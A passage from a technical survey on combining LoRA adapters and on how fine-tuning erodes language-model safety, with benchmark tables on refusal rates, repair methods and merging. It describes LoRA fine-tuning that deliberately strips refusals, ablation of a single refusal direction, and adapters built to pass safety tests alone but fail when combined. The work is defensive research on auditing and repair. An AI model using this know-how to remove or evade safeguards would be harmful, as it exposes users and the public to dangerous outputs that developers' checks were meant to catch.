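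Anyone with 100 examples could also use them to train a new adapter. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one for each task and tested the combinations both without and with it. The base model scored 46.7% on average, and the new adapter alone scored 65.7%. The combinations scored as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| TIES, 30 adapters | 46.7 | 46.6 |
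| Averaging, 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Averaging, all adapters | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Arrow, 30 adapters | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging, 30 adapters | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Best new method, 30 adapters | 65.2 | 67.5 |

Arrow chooses adapters for each token, as X-LoRA does, but needs no training. AdaMerging uses gradients to learn its weights, as LoRA Soups does, but it learns them from examples of the target task and gives each matrix a separate weight. The researchers found the best new method by searching through possible designs.

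Three years after its first tests, LoraHub still improved considerably on the base model, but it fell 9.4 points short of the new adapter, compared with 3.0 points in 2023. This may be partly because 100 examples help ordinary training more than they help a search over a few weights.

Using the single right adapter was much better than averaging it with others, because averaging dilutes it. The new adapter scored 65.7% alone and 53.6% in an average of about 30 adapters, where it had roughly 3% of its normal strength. In an average of nearly a thousand, it made almost no difference.

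The best combination beat the new adapter by 1.8 points. To find out why, Liu and colleagues kept the new adapter and replaced the public ones with random numbers of a similar size. The score was 67.2%, almost the same as with real adapters, so the public adapters had contributed very little knowledge. They suspect that mixing in extra matrices keeps the model from fitting its few examples too closely, though standard techniques for preventing this did not produce the same gain.

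Adapters for related tasks did help. The combinations improved further when the researchers replaced the public collection with adapters they had trained for their other 61 tasks. As they removed the most relevant of these adapters, the advantage shrank until random numbers did about as well.

This may explain why some earlier studies were more optimistic. *Combining Pre-trained LoRA Modules Improves Few-shot Adaptation of Foundation Models*, for example, found that even equal-weight averaging beat both full fine-tuning and a newly trained adapter when examples were scarce. Researchers who train their own adapters often have ones close to the tasks they test, which is usually not true of an operator who downloads whatever is available.

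### Two facts in two adapters

Relevant adapters may still fail to work together. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where each spouse lived. They then combined the two and asked where a person's spouse lived, which requires one fact from each. With six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, the combinations answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step.

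They also proved a version of this result for a simplified one-layer model. Each update responds to its own kind of question. A question that involves both relations partly activates both updates, so the model blends the two stored answers instead of looking up the spouse and then using that name to look up the place.

Accuracy rose to between 74% and 95% when both adapters' training data also included worked two-step examples about invented people. Examples built on different relations helped nearly as much in most of the models. The adapters had lacked training in chaining facts, so whoever trains them needs to know in advance what kind of combination users will want.

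Combining adapters could make a good model worse at mathematics problems. Chen, Hoang and colleagues trained adapters on two easier versions of a set of word problems and tested them on a harder version. Averaging the adapters improved a general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 5% to 10%. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics fell from 68% to 34% with averaging, and to 27% when Arrow chose the adapters.

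Part of this loss may come from the adapters rather than from combining them. The adapters were trained on plain-language solutions, whereas the specialised model was designed to work with code as well, and its calculation errors increased. *LoRA Soups* reported gains on harder mathematics problems, but those mostly changed the numbers and kept the familiar structure. The harder problems here had extra clauses and needed more steps.

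## SafeTune and the Hugging Face census: how fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

An adapter can remove safety behaviour that the developer trained into the base model. Someone can do this on purpose, but it also happens by accident when an adapter is trained on harmless data for an ordinary task. The accidental losses vary widely. In one set of tests from 2026, one small model lost more than four-fifths of its refusals after training on programming data, while another lost almost none.

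### Two findings from 2023

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that someone could use low-rank fine-tuning to deliberately undo the safety training of Meta's open-weight 70-billion-parameter chat model. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused 5. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by a point each, so an operator who tested only the model's ability would have noticed nothing wrong. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to study what fine-tuning can do to a model before releasing its weights, because they cannot undo a release.

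Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured accidental losses of safety too. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of harmless instructions, then gave each model 330 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection, raised this rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 12.1% and 23.9%. Both models lost more protection against some harms, including malware and fraud, than against others.

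Qi and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training data, as Apple does for its own adapters. This reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after Alpaca training from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

Their main Llama results came from full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) made an early comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA, using models that take both images and text. With identical training data, the LoRA versions gave harmful answers more often, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. The data contained some harmful samples, and once the researchers removed them, the two methods did about equally well. LoRA may have learned more from those samples than full fine-tuning did.

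### SafeTune's sixteen adapters

SafeTune is a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift, the loss of safety behaviour that fine-tuning causes. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the effects of harmless training data on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on school mathematics, programming and Dolly's general instructions. They also trained the two Llama models on medical and legal data, for a total of 16 combinations of model and task.

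Every training run used the same settings. Each adapter had rank 16 and $\alpha = 32$, and changed the four attention matrices in every layer. Each run made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002.

The safety measure was the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts:

$$\overline{RR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7} RR_b$$

where $RR_b$ is the refusal rate on set $b$. The sets contain between 200 and 1,290 prompts, and each counts equally. Some prompts ask for something harmful outright and others disguise the request, so even the original models refused only 66% to 80%. The library measures wrongful refusals separately, on 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

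These are the refusal rates, in per cent, before and after training:

| Model | Before | Mathematics | Programming | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 77.5 | 51.1 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 | 33.9 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 47.2 | 43.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | 60.9 | 65.2 | 34.4 | not tested | not tested |

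Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in the other, Gemma trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics reduced refusals least, by an average of 3 percentage points. Training on general instructions reduced them most, by an average of 35 points, with large drops in every model. The effect of training on programming was the least predictable, with a drop of 64.5 points in the smaller Llama model and 0.3 in Qwen. An operator therefore can't infer an adapter's safety from its task, and Seth and colleagues advise measuring it for each adapter.

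The average combines prompt sets with very different results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model with medical training refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Scoring may explain part of this gap. For AdvBench, the library checks for standard refusal openings, so it could count a model that had learned to decline in a doctor's manner as having complied. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences such as Qwen's 0.3 points are meaningless.

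### Why harmless data does damage, and when it doesn't

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) partly explains how harmless answers can weaken refusals. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmless answers, paired with prompts that the model was more or less inclined to refuse. After training, the harm score was 1.07 when the model had initially refused 6% of the prompts and 2.03 when it had refused 88%. Training on the original examples, from a cleaned version of Alpaca, only changed the score from 1.01 to 1.00.

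This probably happens because training on helpful answers to prompts the model would have refused makes it more likely to comply, including with prompts it should refuse. Before training, a developer can check for such examples by running the dataset's prompts through the base model and counting the refusals.

Other studies report different safety effects from those in SafeTune. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on school mathematics, which hardly affected safety in SafeTune. One of its two models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Seth and colleagues also tested. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82% to 95% after ordinary LoRA training on harmless data.

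The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained their LoRA variants for five epochs and tested them after each one. Safety generally got worse in the first one or two epochs and improved later. By the end, only the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer. SafeTune trained its adapters for only one epoch, so it may have tested them when they were near their least safe.

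A late improvement in safety doesn't necessarily mean that the original refusals have returned, though. Qi and colleagues also found that extra epochs did not always make a model more harmful, and suspected that overtrained models had become worse at answering harmful questions. A safety result applies only to the saved version of an adapter that was tested, so operators need to test versions from earlier or later epochs separately.

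### Repairing the loss

Seth and colleagues compared three kinds of repair, which differ in what the person making the repair needs to have.

Task arithmetic needs only two reference models. One is the original model and the other is a copy with additional safety training. The difference between their weights is roughly what the safety training added, and the repair adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model:

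$$\theta_{repaired} = \theta_{tuned} + c\,(\theta_{safe} - \theta_{original})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and $c$ sets the strength of the repair. Once the safe copy exists, the repair takes seconds and needs no training.

SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the beginning and adjusts each training step to reduce its conflict with safety. It can take hours and requires the original training data. The third method, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from the fine-tuned model and trains it to be less likely to produce a collection of harmful answers.

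The researchers illustrated the differences with four of their fine-tuned models. These are the average refusal rates, in per cent:

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
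| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

In the three cases where fine-tuning caused large losses, task arithmetic recovered 68% to 84% of what was lost. The slower methods raised refusals above the original level every time. This may not be an improvement, because the comparison leaves out wrongful refusals.

Some repairs preserved or improved the model's performance on its task. With SafeGrad, the larger Llama model scored 8.9 points higher on mathematics than after ordinary fine-tuning, but SCRUB reduced the mathematics score to zero. Several other methods applied during fine-tuning barely helped and did not carry over from one model family to another.

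The strength of a repair matters as much as the method. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell by only about 2 points. Task arithmetic with $c = 0.2$ raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. At full strength, it cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, leaving the model far worse than before the repair. An operator who repairs an adapter therefore has to rerun the safety and task tests.

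The researchers acknowledge limits to their results. They trained for one epoch with fixed settings, ran no full fine-tuning for comparison, and did not test multi-turn conversations. A side study with other datasets and ranks suggested that some of the patterns persist, but longer training might change them. The researchers also caused all the drift in their main comparison themselves, so they knew exactly how each model had changed and had the right reference models for repairing it. An operator who downloads someone else's adapter may know neither the training data nor the settings.

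### Fine-tunes from the Hugging Face Hub

*Safety Direction Adapter*, by Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, begins with a January 2026 census of models that other people had published on the Hugging Face Hub. Han and Takahashi looked at text-generation models with 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024 and picked the four with the most fine-tunes: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a small DeepSeek model.

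Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of these four and searched the descriptions for words about fine-tuning or safety, which left 1,298. They then used a language model to check whether each description explained the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Only 147 mentioned safety, and 65 covered all four points. They chose a varied set by hand from the better-documented models and eventually kept only the Llama and Qwen families.

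The sample favours models with good descriptions, and the researchers deliberately included models whose publishers had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals, so its averages can't show how often fine-tunes on the Hub are unsafe.

The sample also contains few adapters. The paper counts 12 fine-tunes, but one is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which the instruction-tuned model was itself derived from. Of the other 11, three appear to have been trained with LoRA or a close relative, and only one is listed as an adapter rather than a complete model. LoRA was more common in a supplementary set of eight larger models, six of which used it.

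Han and Takahashi tested the models on 15 benchmarks and combined the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. These are the averages for the original instruction-tuned models and for the fine-tunes:

| Score | Llama original | Llama fine-tunes | Qwen original | Qwen fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
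| Answering harmless prompts | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |

The Llama fine-tunes lost 4.9 points of resistance to harmful requests on average. Excluding the pretrained model, the average loss was 3.1 points. The Qwen fine-tunes lost none of this resistance, but they refused many more harmless prompts. In both families, fine-tuning reduced general ability more than safety.

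Individual models varied much more than the averages. Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama model trained on instructions with worked reasoning, became 6.2 points more resistant to harmful requests. A Qwen model trained to use tools gained 18.5 points, while a Qwen programming model called Sushi-Coder lost 13.5.

All three LoRA models lost safety, by 14.2, 13.5 and 3.1 points, but two of them, both Llama models, may not have been very safe to begin with. In the layer that the researchers measured, their weights differed from the instruction-tuned model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the pretrained model's did. No other Llama fine-tune of this size differed by more than 3.8%. This suggests that their publishers started from the pretrained model, which lacked the refusal training that Meta gave the instruction-tuned one. If so, Sushi-Coder is the only clear example in the smaller set of a LoRA fine-tune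 that lost safety.

The safety score may be insensitive to some changes in behaviour. One Llama model lost only 1.9 points even though its publisher had deliberately removed its refusals. Every test began with a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, which may have raised the scores of some weaker models. The scoring was also noisy. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and in a check on about 276,000 answers all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips.

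### Why a small update can be enough

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found that refusal in the chat models they tested depended largely on one direction in the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. They located it by comparing the average vectors for harmful and harmless instructions:

$$r = \mu_{harmful} - \mu_{harmless}$$

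Removing this component from the vectors at every layer led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions to begin complying, and adding it led them to refuse harmless instructions. The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal in those models.

This helps explain why a low-rank adapter can have such a large effect. Even a rank-1 update can change a layer's output along one direction, so if refusal depends on one direction or a handful, a small adapter has enough capacity to disrupt it. The adapter's training doesn't have to target refusal to do this, as long as it shifts something that refusal relies on.

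Later work has complicated this picture, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that could control refusal, rather than one. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it, so a model tricked into answering may still internally represent the request as harmful. If the same is true of fine-tuned models, it might help explain why quick repairs recover so much, since a repair would only have to reconnect recognition to refusal. This is speculative because their evidence came from prompts designed to get past refusals, rather than from fine-tuning.

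*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions were more alike. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A single direction may therefore control how often a model refuses without fully describing how it refuses.

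Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to act on the refusal direction in any simple way. In Han and Takahashi's 1–2-billion-parameter models, the changes to the weights were no better aligned with this direction than random changes would be. The direction turned a long way in some fine-tunes and hardly at all in others, but how far it turned was only weakly related to how much a model's overall score dropped. In Sushi-Coder, it barely moved even though the score dropped a lot. An update can still affect refusals indirectly, through its effect on later layers.

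As a further objection, Seth and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), who found that the weight changes behind safety and those behind ability are not neatly separable. If so, avoiding a particular set of directions does not guarantee that an adapter will leave safety unchanged.

### A patch built from one direction

The refusal direction can also be used defensively. The patch in *Safety Direction Adapter* starts from a direction $v$, which the researchers compute from the original instruction-tuned model's responses to harmful and harmless prompts. It then changes a weight matrix $W$ by

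$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Whatever a layer produces along $v$, the patched layer produces $1 + \lambda$ times as much. With $\lambda = 0.2$, as in the main version for small models, a component of 5 becomes 6, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

This update has rank 1, so an operator can store, load and remove it like any other LoRA adapter. It needs no training, and computing the directions takes one or two minutes on a single GPU. The same update works on any fine-tune of that base model with matching dimensions.

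On the Llama fine-tunes, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points, from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. Resistance to cyber misuse rose by 2.9 points, general ability didn't change, and willingness to answer harmless prompts fell by 2.1 points. Across all four scores, the patch recovered about 55% of the loss from fine-tuning, compared with 36% on the Qwen fine-tunes. On Qwen, the patch mostly raised the two misuse scores and didn't reduce the biggest problem, the refusal of harmless prompts.

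The patch lowered the average score of three of the eight Llama models, including Vikhr-Instruct. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, it raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but reduced willingness to answer harmless prompts by 7.6, so the average fell slightly. An operator who attached the patch to every adapter without testing would make some of them worse.

The size of the safety gain also depends heavily on the judge. When Han and Takahashi rescored the small Llama models' answers with one judge at a time, the Qwen judge's scores showed a gain of 12.1 points, while the Llama and Gemma judges' scores each showed a loss of 0.1. The researchers treat their figures as a guide to whether safety rose or fell rather than to the exact size of the change, but even that seems too confident when two of the three judges' scores showed no improvement. They also warn that others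 could misuse the directions to weaken refusals, and plan to review that risk before releasing them.

### Refusal is only part of safety

Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful in the job it was trained for while barely changing how often it refuses general harmful prompts. In their second case study, Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that pushed it towards unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision with a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

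The original model refused only 8.3% of the unfair-lending prompts, and the fine-tuned one refused none. The lending percentages are all consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The same mismatch appeared after two of the repairs. The assistant refused 97.5% of general harmful prompts, more than it ever had, but still gave a discriminatory reason in 83.3% of its answers about lending. This model would have passed a general refusal test, so an operator also needs to test for the harms that a particular task makes likely.

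### Small models and frontier models

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the leading commercial ones. Within that range, and slightly above it, size has no clear effect. In Han and Takahashi's supplementary tests, fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were on average 1.4 points more resistant to harmful requests than the original, while fine-tunes of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were 2.3 points less resistant. Both results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because each group had four fine-tunes and some of them were deliberately made to refuse less.

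The older studies included some of the strongest models of their day. Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a widely used commercial model. Zhan and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning could also remove refusal training from GPT-4. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model. But developers have had several years to improve refusal training, so these results can't show how well it would withstand fine-tuning in current frontier models.

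Companies that keep their weights private also have defences that an open model lacks. They run the fine-tuning themselves, so they can screen the training data, add safety examples and test the result before anyone uses it. OpenAI was already screening data in 2023. But screening for harmful content does little to prevent accidental drift in safety behaviour, because the data that causes it contains nothing harmful.

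The harm from a loss of refusals depends on what the base model can do. Seth and colleagues point out that a lower refusal rate is not evidence that a model has learned anything dangerous. It only makes the model more likely to output information it had already learned, which is not very much for a model with 1 billion parameters. The same drop in a frontier model would be far more serious.

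## What happens to refusals when adapters are added together

Testing each adapter separately doesn't show how safe the model is with two of them active at once. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters can each pass a safety test but fail it when combined. Ding designed those adapters to do this, so the result proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how often they happen by accident. The evidence on accidental failures is thinner and comes from a small control experiment in the same paper and from studies of ordinary model merging, few of which tested LoRA adapters in pairs.

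### One coding adapter, two partners

The control experiment used Llama 3 8B and an ordinary adapter trained on programming data. Ding combined this adapter with each of two others, one for writing style and one for mathematics, by adding the updates. Both of these kept refusing harmful requests when used alone. These are the rates in per cent, with harmful answers scored by the HarmBench classifier:

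| Active adapters | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Style | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Coding | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Coding and style | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Coding and mathematics | 4.3 | 1.7 |

The adapters' separate effects did not add up when they were combined. On its own, the coding adapter raised the attack success rate by 10.4 points, while the style adapter lowered it by 4.7 and the mathematics adapter by 4.0. Simple addition would give a rate of 11.3% for coding plus style and 12.0% for coding plus mathematics. Instead, the style adapter gave no protection once the coding adapter was active, while the mathematics adapter more than offset the coding adapter's increase. An operator could not have guessed which of the two would help, because they had looked almost equally safe on their own.

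Ding takes these results as evidence that the severe failure depends on a particular pair of adapters and is not a general side effect of merging. That seems right but incomplete, because the largest loss of safety in the table came from the coding adapter alone, which nearly tripled the base model's rate.

This small comparison used one base model and three adapters, two of which Ding had built for the attack. The scores also depend on the judge, since Llama Guard 3 scored the unmodified model at 26.4% on the same benchmark and the HarmBench classifier scored it at 5.6%.

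Still, there is little reason to expect attack success rates to add up. The updates add at each layer, but the model as a whole is not linear, and the outcome is usually a choice between refusing and answering. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 1.0, and that a harmful prompt raises the signal to 1.5. If two ordinary adapters each happen to lower the signal by 0.3, the model still refuses with either one alone (1.2) but answers with both (0.9). A refusal test records only whether the model refuses, so an adapter that lowers the signal almost to the threshold gets the same score as one that doesn't lower it at all.

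### What merging studies found

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Later studies have examined how much the merged model's safety depends on which models are merged and how much on the merging method.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined three versions of Llama-3-8B. The instruction-tuned version gave harmful answers to 21.5% of HarmBench prompts, the mathematics version to 42.0% and the coding version to 61.25%. When they merged the instruction-tuned and coding versions using four existing methods, the rate ranged, depending on the method, from 17.25%, lower than either version's, to 45.0%, about twice the instruction-tuned version's. Adding the mathematics version lowered the rate with three of the methods and raised it with the fourth.

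Their Mistral results bear more directly on whether a merged model can be less safe than its parts. The instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 54.75% and the mathematics model 46.0%, while the merged model scored 62.0% with TIES and 63.75% with a method called Model Breadcrumbs. Nobody had designed the two models to fail together. However, neither was safe to begin with, so these results don't show what happens when two adapters that have each passed a safety test are combined.

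These merges are also riskier than adding adapters on a server because they start from a model that has only been pretrained. The refusal training is therefore one of the updates being merged, and a merging method can dilute it or trim it away. On an adapter server, the base model's refusal training stays at full strength.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, used the arrangement that resembles serving. They took three instruction-tuned models and added either a harmless mathematics adapter or the update from a public model whose publisher had removed its refusals. With four merging methods and five weights, this made 120 merged models. Each answered 400 HarmBench prompts, and an answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for plain addition of the weighted update:

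| Base model | Added update | Nothing added | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals removed | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals removed | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
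| Mistral-7B | Refusals removed | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

On Mistral, an adapter trained on harmless mathematics did as much damage to safety at full weight as an update from a model without refusals. On the other two models, the mathematics adapter seemed to improve safety, but the researchers attribute the apparent improvement mostly to how the judges scored prompts about copyrighted text.

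The weight mattered a great deal. At 0.2, the update without refusals hardly changed Llama's score, but at 1.0 it tripled the score. The merging method hardly mattered, as the four methods were always within 3.5 points of one another. This probably doesn't contradict *LED-Merging*, because the study added only one update at a time, which left a method such as TIES with no conflict between updates to resolve. For the same reason, the study can't show how two adapters would affect each other.

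It also compared plain harmful prompts with deliberate attempts to get past the refusals. Merged models with similar scores on the plain prompts differed widely in how well they withstood attack, so passing the easier, plain test doesn't show that a combination will resist attack. Much of the weakness was already in the base model.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. It merged all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models and found attack success rates near zero on plain AdvBench prompts. But these prompts are easy to refuse. In Ding's tests, Llama 3 8B scored 0% on AdvBench and 5.6% on HarmBench, so AdvBench could miss a moderate drop in refusals.

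### Which update wins

A merged model can keep its refusals but lose some other safety behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt was on a four-level scale, and another to refuse adversarial prompts. The first graded 77.0% of prompts correctly and the second refused 88.0% of attacks. They merged the two with equal weights, using four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but they graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

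The two updates hardly overlapped in direction, so they weren't cancelling each other, but the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, it refused 77.0% of attacks on its own, but only 29% to 69% after merging. Grading accuracy stayed low, at 20.0% or less, so size can't be the whole explanation. These were full fine-tunes of one small model, and the researchers did not try other weights.

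If adapters behave similarly, a safety adapter with a small update could lose much of its effect when added to a task adapter with a large one. Such differences occur among public adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) combined four of them on Llama-3.1-8B, and the mathematics adapter's update was about ten times as large as any of the others.

At full strength, the four adapters together reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, accuracy was 70.5% on mathematics and 56.1% on programming. In a repeat of the experiment, the loss in mathematics grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points when the collection included just one unsuitable adapter, which had been trained for an earlier version of the base model.

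Aharon and colleagues did not measure refusals. If refusals vary with strength as these abilities did, a combination could pass a safety test at half strength and fail it at full strength, and an operator should treat the two versions as different models.

### How many combinations need a test

Since the parts don't predict the whole, the remaining option is to test the combinations themselves. The number of pairs among $n$ adapters is

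$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $n$. Ding uses the example of a repository with 10,000 adapters to argue that checking every combination is infeasible.

How infeasible depends on the size of the combinations. Suppose a test consists of 400 prompts with 200-token answers, and one GPU generates about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly what Punica managed with a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023. Each combination then takes 80 seconds, leaving out the time for the judge:

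| | 20 approved adapters | 10,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 49,995,000 |
| Time for all pairs on one GPU | 4 hours | 127 years |
| Triples | 1,140 | 167 billion |
| Time for all triples on one GPU | 25 hours | 420,000 years |

Testing the 50 million pairs would be expensive but feasible for a large company, taking about seven weeks on a thousand spare GPUs. There are too many triples, let alone larger sets, to test them all.

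Few operators are in the repository's position, though, because an operator decides what its own server runs, while a repository can't control which of its adapters people combine. If a product uses five fixed combinations of its 20 adapters, the operator only has to test those five, plus any adapters it also serves alone. The other 185 or more pairs can't harm anyone on that server as long as nobody can request them.

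An operator can enforce this fairly simply. Two adapters whose updates are added can be stored as one larger adapter, so the operator can name each tested combination in the adapter store and reject requests for any others. Each combination then has fixed members and fixed weights. If the operator allows every pair and triple of 20 adapters, changing one adapter means retesting 19 pairs and 171 triples, which takes another four hours by the same estimate.

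This answers much of the objection that there are too many combinations to test, at least for accidental losses that a refusal test can detect. It helps less when users choose the weights. With only five weight settings per adapter, the 190 pairs become 4,750 different models and the 1,140 triples become 142,500. One GPU would need over four days to test the pairs and over four months to test the triples. Even after all those tests, behaviour can change a lot between two neighbouring settings. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, the attack success rate against Llama with the refusal-free update rose from 38.0% at a weight of 0.8 to 53.0% at 1.0.

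Negative weights widen the range further. LoraHub allows them, and a search by Aharon and colleagues selected a weight of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter because this best preserved the base model's score on school mathematics. A search that optimized only task performance might also give a safety adapter a negative weight. With a gate such as X-LoRA's, which sets new weights for every token, the operator can't test a fixed list of combinations. The operator has to test the whole system with the gate running, and the test covers only the weights that the gate produces for the test prompts.

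The hardest case is when users can combine any adapters from a large public collection. Testing a random sample of pairs gives only a loose upper limit on the rate of accidental failures. If 300 random pairs all pass, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of pairs are unsafe. But 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs, so nearly 500,000 could still be unsafe. The sample would also almost certainly miss a single pair that someone had built to fail.

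A service that wants to offer this choice could instead test each combination when a user first requests it, at the exact weights requested, and keep the result for later users. Each test would take 80 seconds of GPU time, plus judging, so the first user would wait briefly, but the service would avoid testing the millions of pairs that nobody requests.

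## CLEAR and other ways to build or restore safety with an adapter

SafeTune's repairs and the Safety Direction Adapter try to fix unsafe variants. Both apply the same correction to every prompt, so they may also make the model refuse harmless requests. A method from August 2026 tries to avoid this by applying a safety adapter strongly to harmful prompts and weakly to the rest.

### A gate on the safety adapter

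*CLEAR* (2026) adds two parts to a frozen base model: a safety adapter and a small network called a gate. In each adapted layer, the model computes

$$h' = (W + g(x)\,\Delta W)\,h$$

where $h$ is the layer's input vector, $\Delta W$ is the safety adapter's update, and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate computes for the prompt $x$. At 0 the model is simply the base model, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. X-LoRA's gate, which is meant to improve task performance, computes new weights for every token and layer. CLEAR's gate computes one number per prompt, and the server uses it until the answer is finished.

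The server first runs each prompt through the base model with the safety adapter off. The gate averages the model's internal vectors from three middle and late layers and turns the result into a score that sets the adapter's strength. The server then processes the prompt again with the adapter at that strength and generates the answer. At the speed Addagada measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, this second pass would add about 0.15 seconds for a prompt of 2,119 tokens.

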